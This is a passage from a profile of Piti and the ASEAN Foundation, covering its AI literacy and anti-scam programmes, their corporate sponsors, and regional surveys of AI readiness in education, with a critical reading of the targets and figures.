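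The Foundation's main literacy programme is now AI Ready ASEAN. It is modelled on the ASEAN Digital Literacy Programme, which Piti inherited and which ended in 2024. Google.org gave that earlier programme $1.58 million to help people, especially parents, teachers, the elderly and people with disabilities, recognise false information online. The Foundation and 15 local partners trained about 1,500 master trainers, who then teach others in their own communities. By the end of 2023 they had reached about 188,000 people through 2,579 training sessions. The Foundation has since planned an ASEAN Digital Academy, which is to offer its digital literacy and cybersecurity courses on one platform, with a community of fact-checkers.

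**Economic opportunity.** AI for MSMEs Advancement has a target of 120,000 small firms, far more than the Foundation had attempted with businesses before. The Foundation's three-month digital skills course with Huawei, announced in the 2024 report, was for 120 firms. A second programme for small firms, ASEAN SOAR, began in 2025 with TikTok and covers digital marketing, live selling and using TikTok Shop. ASEAN Foundation's *ASEAN SOAR Together Builds Digital Readiness for Regional MSMEs* describes online training sessions held with the ASEAN Business Advisory Council.

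These courses address a weakness of small firms different from those in Piti's research. In the 2013 survey, small Thai manufacturers often did not know how to claim a lower tariff. A firm that learns to sell by live video may find customers in Malaysia, but it will still need to know the customs rules to ship the goods. The Foundation's listed activities for SOAR and the Huawei course do not include certificates of origin or trade agreements, which seems a missed opportunity for an organisation led by a trade economist.

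**Protection from scams.** Southeast Asia lost an estimated $23.6 billion to digital fraud in 2024, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN Foundation launches $5-M anti-scam push* (2026). In Singapore in September 2025, Piti announced an anti-scam programme with $5 million from Google.org. In VTV's *ASEAN Foundation launches regional Anti-scam initiative at Global Summit* (2025), he argued that scams take away people's trust and dignity as well as their money. The Foundation formally launched the programme as Scam Ready ASEAN the following spring at a Google event in Kuala Lumpur, according to cj.my's *ASEAN Foundation rolls out scam awareness initiative across region*.

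The target is to build awareness among 3 million people, and 2,000 master trainers are to teach at least 550,000 of them in more depth. One of the trainers' tools is "Be Scam Ready", a game that Google developed from inoculation theory, the idea that people resist a trick better if they have already met a harmless version of it. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN Foundation launches plan to combat online scams* adds that the Foundation will work with 20 local organisations in all 11 member states and hold nine policy dialogues.

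All of these figures are targets, and the launch reports give no results. The earlier literacy programme cost a little over $8 per person trained, and Scam Ready ASEAN has about $9 for each of the 550,000 people it aims to train, so by this rough comparison its budget looks sufficient. Finding enough trainer capacity may be harder, since each trainer would have to teach 275 people, compared with about 125 in the earlier programme.

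**Wellbeing** is the least developed part. The Foundation lists no programme devoted to it in its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 or in its 2025 profile, although some of the literacy training touches on it. One Indonesian school counsellor who took the digital literacy course now uses it to warn pupils and other teachers about online dangers, after seeing students suffer from fraud and cyberbullying.

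### Who pays

In 2023 the Foundation received about $2.25 million. Five companies or their charitable arms provided 80% of it: the Maybank Foundation ($606,332), Google.org ($475,231), SAP ($320,000), TikTok ($300,000) and Huawei ($104,018). Most of the rest came from ASEAN's own members, the Foundation's investments and bodies tied to Japan, China and the United States. Project income rose to $6.7 million in 2024, more than three times the project grants of the year before. Google.org's new AI programme probably explains much of the increase.

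ASEAN's governments contributed $150,000 in 2024, or about $1 for every $45 of project income. This did not cover the Foundation's operating costs of $274,895. Investments and income from managing projects covered the rest of those costs, so losing a few large sponsors would leave less money for the office as well as the programmes.

This dependence is a concern, partly because several sponsors pay for training in their own products. Students in the data competition work with SAP's analytics software, small firms learn to sell on TikTok Shop, and Huawei takes students to its headquarters in China and offers firms a place in its cloud programme. The skills are useful, but a shopkeeper in Laos might do better on another platform and is unlikely to hear about it in a course that TikTok pays for. Scam Ready ASEAN raises a similar issue. Training users to spot fraud is worthwhile, but it also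 puts the burden on them, when technology companies could do more to keep fraudulent advertisements and accounts off their services. When the programme was announced, Google's Wilson White defended it as a "whole-of-society approach" that includes governments and industry. The policy dialogues could in principle cover what companies owe their users.

Governments also have interests in what they fund. In 2024 South Korea's mission to ASEAN paid for 33 young influencers to publish 572 posts about relations between ASEAN and Korea. One stated aim was to promote South Korea as a "Global Pivotal State", a foreign-policy slogan of its government at the time.

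In the Foundation's defence, ASEAN's governments designed it to work this way. Under the 2000 agreement, it is to "actively raise funds" from sources that include private corporations, and the governments' own ambassadors approve the projects. In the 2023 report, Piti thanked partners and sponsors for support he called the "bedrock" of the Foundation's achievements. The $150,000 a year from its members would hardly have paid for three months of eYAA. The stronger complaint is that neither annual report includes an independent evaluation of a programme, so outsiders have little way to tell whether participants gained as much as the sponsors did.

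## The AI literacy programme and his statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

### How the first phase worked

AI Ready ASEAN is the Foundation's programme to teach AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI tools, judge their output and recognise their risks. It began on 3 October 2024, according to the Vietnamese business magazine Doanh Nhân Plus (2024). Piti helped open the launch forum alongside ASEAN's Secretary-General and Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to The Story Thailand's *ASEAN Foundation supported by Google.org to launch USD 5M AI literacy programme*.

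The money for the programme, $5 million over two and a half years, came from Google.org. The ASEAN Foundation says on the programme's website that it aims to reach 5.5 million people in ten countries and to train 2,000 master trainers, who would teach 800,000 people in depth. The ten countries do not include Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN a year after the launch.

According to the ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026), master trainers, mostly teachers and local leaders, take a 20-hour course on AI and how to teach it, then give 12-hour workshops to students, parents and teachers. The workshops cover how AI models learn from data, how to write a good prompt, and problems such as bias, privacy and deepfakes. Teachers also learn to deal with plagiarism, and parents learn what AI tools may do with their children's data.

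Most people receive much less than this, attending a single 60-minute session modelled on the American non-profit Code.org's Hour of Code. Participants build a simple game from blocks of code, or solve logic puzzles on paper where there are no computers. The session ends with a group discussion. The Foundation also runs an online platform, AI Class ASEAN. Sinar Daily's *ASEAN Foundation, Google.org launch AI Class ASEAN to boost AI literacy* describes 70 localised modules, a chatbot and discussion forums in several languages.

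The grant comes to about 91 cents for each of the 5.5 million people. Each trainer would have to teach 400 people in depth, about three times as many as trainers reached in the Foundation's earlier digital literacy programme. Only about 15% of the total would take the 12-hour course, and the other 4.7 million would get one hour of training. But the longer course would account for about two-thirds of the total learning hours, which means much of the programme's value depends on that smaller group.

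### Results to date

The Foundation passed its overall target early. In Manila in February 2026, the project manager, Diera Gala Paksi, said the programme had reached 5.7 million people and had over 3,000 master trainers, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN Foundation launches Digital Outlook, flags AI readiness gaps* (2026). Far fewer people had completed advanced courses. GMA News' *ASEAN study flags AI readiness gap as use surges across region* puts the number at just over 100,000, and Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) gives a similar figure.

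| Group | Training | Target | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master trainers | 20 hours | 2,000 | Over 3,000 |
| In-depth learners | 12 hours | 800,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Everyone reached | Mostly 60 minutes | 5.5 million | 5.7 million |

Sixteen months into the thirty-month programme, the Foundation had met about an eighth of its target for in-depth training. Roughly 2% of the people it had reached had finished the longer course, compared with the planned 15%. That is only about 33 learners per trainer, although many trainers had probably not finished teaching.

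The terms for trainers may be part of the problem. AI Singapore asks each trainer to teach at least 120 people within ten months. If every country set that minimum and all 2,000 planned trainers only just met it, they would teach 240,000 people. With 3,000 trainers the figure would be 360,000, still less than half the target.

By December 2026 the programme had reached more than 11 million people, 2.3 million of them in the Philippines, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI READY ASEAN REACHES 11 MILLION PEOPLE AND LAUNCHES ITS NEXT PHASE* (2026). That is twice the target, and the cost was about 45 cents a person if the original grant covered everything. Project AGAP.AI, an AI education programme in the Philippines, drew on the Foundation's modules. Supplying modules to programmes like this is probably the cheapest way to grow, since a national education system already has teachers and classrooms.

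Participants can learn in an hour that a chatbot can invent a source, but they can't get much practice at catching it. Some have gone further. The ASEAN Secretariat lists projects including a tool for planning flood rescue routes in Malaysia and another that records traditional dance movements as 3D models. In interviews, students in the Philippines and Myanmar who had thought coding was only for experts said that making a game gave them confidence. These stories are encouraging, but they come from people the programme picked, so they are weak evidence about the typical participant.

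### The ASEAN Digital Outlook

The Foundation presented two studies at the Manila meeting on 9 February 2026. One was the *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, a survey of digital policy, cybersecurity and digital skills in ten countries. The ASEAN Secretariat published it in July, but the data are from before October 2025. IDNA Solutions did the research, and the listed contributors include Piti, eight of his colleagues and four people from Google.

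For the cybersecurity chapter, the team surveyed eight countries and relied on published documents for Malaysia and Vietnam. It counted 22 initiatives, 36 regulations and 11 policies between 2020 and 2025. The text gives the total as 66, but the parts add up to 69. Governments plan another 46 measures over the next five years, which gives the Outlook its headline increase of 67%. These figures count documents, some of them not yet written, so they are better evidence of what governments intend than of how safe people are online. The Outlook also cites more telling figures from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. In the region, 73% of scam victims reported the scam to the payment service they had used, but only 22% recovered any of their money.

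The researchers found that governments run many digital literacy programmes to improve access and skills but rarely check whether they work. Evaluation was the least developed of the five kinds of activity the researchers compared. The Foundation's annual reports show that it has the same weakness. The Outlook uses AI Ready ASEAN as its case study of industry's contribution. The Foundation and Google both helped produce the document, so the chapter is more useful as a description of the programme than as a judgement on it.

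The age of the data is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the other subjects. The Outlook puts generative AI at the "peak of inflated expectations", the stage when a technology is heavily publicised but unproven in wide use. This fits poorly with the Outlook's own survey figures, in which 80% of students use AI for their assignments. It also describes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement as still under negotiation, though members have since signed it.

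### The study of AI readiness in education

The other study, *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Readiness in ASEAN Educational Contexts*, covers students, educators and parents in ten countries. STIPI, a policy institute at King Mongkut's University of Technology Thonburi in Bangkok, carried it out with Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and presented preliminary results in August 2025 (STIPI, 2025). The Outlook reports answers from the university's survey of 710 educators and 1,785 students aged 18 or over.

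Tech for Good Institute's *How Prepared Are ASEAN's Education Systems for an AI-Driven Future?* (2026) examined personal, institutional and ethical readiness. It found that personal readiness was high in every country and institutional readiness was the lowest of the three. Most respondents lived outside capital cities, so interest in AI is not limited to the richest urban areas. Among students, 87% used AI to search for information and 75% for help with writing. Parents had the lowest AI literacy, which limits how much they can help their children at home.

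The Outlook reports that 56% of educators said their institution had a vision or policy for AI, but only 44% said it had adequate resources and 41% said it had enough technical expertise. Only 38% said it gave adequate support to learners with disabilities.

News outlets reported results for individual countries, and those for Indonesia and Vietnam contradict the headline of The Nation's *Thailand Leads ASEAN in AI Adoption* (2026). *ASEAN report finds region eager for AI but lacking guidance* (Aqil, 2026) gives a higher rate for Indonesian students than Thailand's, and VTV's *ASEAN foundation launches ASEAN digital outlook and the first look of AI* (2026) does the same for Vietnamese educators.

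| Country | Students who use generative AI | Educators who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 95.25% | 46.2% |
| Thailand | 90.29% | 81.34% |
| Vietnam | 89.26% | 81.85% |
| Philippines | 83.40% | 73.07% |

The survey is too small to justify reporting the figures to decimal places. If the country figures come from the sample in the Outlook, an even split would mean about 180 students and 70 educators per country. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be around four percentage points for students and nine for educators, so the survey cannot show whether Thailand or Vietnam ranks higher. The figure for Indonesian educators is too far below the others to be due to chance alone, but it could reflect which teachers answered.

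All of these figures are self-reported. They show that most students have tried AI and are willing to admit it, even for schoolwork, although 57% think using it for assignments counts as plagiarism, but not how often or how well they use it. *The Nation* calls the Thai respondents "regular users", while Aqil reports only that Indonesian students "had used" such tools. People with no interest in AI are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, which would push the figures up.

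Self-reports are least reliable when they measure skill. In the survey, 77% of students said they could verify AI output, and 84% said they often checked it. Their teachers described students who handed in invented references and could not explain them. Both accounts could be true of different students, but a short test with a few false citations would have been more informative than asking people whether they can spot one.

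### What Piti says about AI

Piti's main argument is that people have taken up AI before their schools and governments were ready. GMA News quoted him as saying in Manila that he was seeing "AI use grow faster than our systems' ability to guide it". Other outlets worded the remark differently. *The Nation* used "govern" instead of "guide", which puts more of the responsibility on lawmakers. "Guide" fits the education study better, because the study's clearest evidence is about training and support for teachers. In VOI's *AI Ready ASEAN Research Reveals AI Readiness Gap in the Education World*, he adds that the question is now whether institutions, educators and the public are ready for AI, rather than whether people use it.

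The survey supports both parts of his argument, at least in education. According to STIPI, he had already stressed that agencies needed to work together on AI in schools when he opened a research event in Jakarta in July 2025.

When the Daily Tribune asked what ASEAN should fix within a year, Piti named infrastructure, institutions and people. He expected the fastest gains from the last, which he calls "peopleware". Although his Foundation works in this area, his view is reasonable, because a government can train a few thousand teachers in a year but may need several years to pass a law on AI.

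Piti wants people to become "AI citizens", not just AI users. At the launch in 2024 he spoke of giving every citizen the tools to "navigate and shape" a changing technology. The courses do a fair amount to help people navigate AI, since they teach them to question a chatbot's answers, but they do less to help people shape it. Shaping AI would mean having a say in how schools, employers and governments use it, which the Foundation mostly leaves to its policy meetings.

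**AI and jobs.** Piti holds that AI transforms jobs and does not replace them. Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI transforms jobs better than the claim that it does not replace them. Generative AI could reshape the jobs of nearly one in four workers in ASEAN, with women and young workers hit hardest, according to Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*. The article forecasts that the severity of the disruption will depend on preparation and policy, which supports the case for programmes like his.

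But Piti's statement in Manila that "AI will not replace people" is too strong, because a technology can transform a job for most of the people who do it and end it for the rest. If AI lets three clerks do the work of four, the employer may keep three in a changed job and let the fourth go, or the lower cost may bring in enough new business to keep all four. The outcome depends on demand and will differ between industries, much as it does when a country cuts tariffs, a pattern trade economists know well.

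He said it while discussing people's fear of AI, after Paksi had been asked about schools that reject it outright. He described a teacher who had resisted AI, later took the Foundation's training and then taught thousands of others as a master trainer. Reassurance may well be the best way to persuade such a teacher to take the training, but a student choosing a career needs a franker answer, particularly if young workers are among the most exposed.

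**Risks and AI safety.** The risks Piti discusses are mostly ones that ordinary users meet, such as scams, over-reliance on AI and unequal access to it. In the survey, 63% of students said they rely heavily on AI to finish their work, which suggests that over-reliance deserves the attention he gives it. Paksi writes about over-reliance at more length in *Preparing ASEAN Education Systems for an AI-Driven Future*, and worries that students who lean on AI tutors will miss out on learning with other people.

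Piti does not appear to have spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI systems, including whether developers can control them or prevent their use in serious attacks. His slides from October 2025 list the ASEAN AI Safety Network, a regional initiative, and the Outlook includes it in a table of ASEAN's AI policies without explaining what it does. In the Foundation's courses, "AI safety" has a narrower meaning and covers matters such as privacy, deepfakes and misinformation.

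A 12-hour course has room for an hour on what governments should require of AI companies, because people will have to form a view on that as citizens and not only as users of AI. A foundation that teaches the public can reasonably leave the technical side to others, though, and ASEAN has a separate working group of officials on AI governance.

### The second phase

In May 2026 AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, announced that AI Ready ASEAN would become part of its AI Opportunity Fund in the programme's next phase (AVPN, 2026). The fund pays for AI training across Asia and the Pacific. Google.org added $10 million to it at the same time, but that money is also for workers, small firms and creators, and for countries outside ASEAN, so only part of it will go to the Foundation's programme.

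The Foundation then took the plan to SOM-ED, ASEAN's meeting of senior education officials, which endorsed it. According to a September release on ThaiPR.NET, the programme runs until the end of 2028 with support from Google.org and the Asian Development Bank, and aims to give practical AI skills to 1.7 million students, schoolteachers and university lecturers. Local partners will adapt the curriculum for each country and run the training, and the Foundation will work with each education ministry to fit the programme to national policy. The endorsement should make that work easier, but each ministry still decides what its schools teach.

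The target is less than a third of the first phase's, which is probably an improvement. Piti said in the release that the first phase had shown people were ready to learn, and that he now wanted to go beyond awareness and make applied skills part of the education system. Teachers are to learn how to use AI in their lessons, and students how to use it for study, research and work. This addresses the main criticism in the education study, that existing courses are often too far from classroom practice.

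The new target of 1.7 million will also be harder to meet, because it is more than twice the 800,000 people whom the first phase was supposed to train in depth and about 17 times the number who had finished by February 2026. The difficulty will depend largely on whom the Foundation counts. The release describes training for schoolteachers, university students and lecturers, so schoolchildren may be counted because their teacher took a course. That is a sensible way to reach them, but the number of teachers who change their lessons would then matter more than the 1.7 million.

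In November AVPN named 28 local partners for the fund's work across the region and opened a learning platform in 16 languages, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Opportunity Fund Expands AI Skills Training Across Asia Pacific* (2026). Gadgets Magazine reported on 6 December that the Foundation had launched the new phase at its fourth regional policy meeting, held in Singapore that month.

The programme's long-term funding is not settled. The Outlook proposes keeping the training free by moving from corporate grants to national digital budgets, and eventually making AI literacy a compulsory school subject. The Philippines has gone some way towards this, since its education department is developing a national AI curriculum with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the education programme Day of AI. Google.org still funds the regional programme, though the development bank's support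 slightly widens its funding base.
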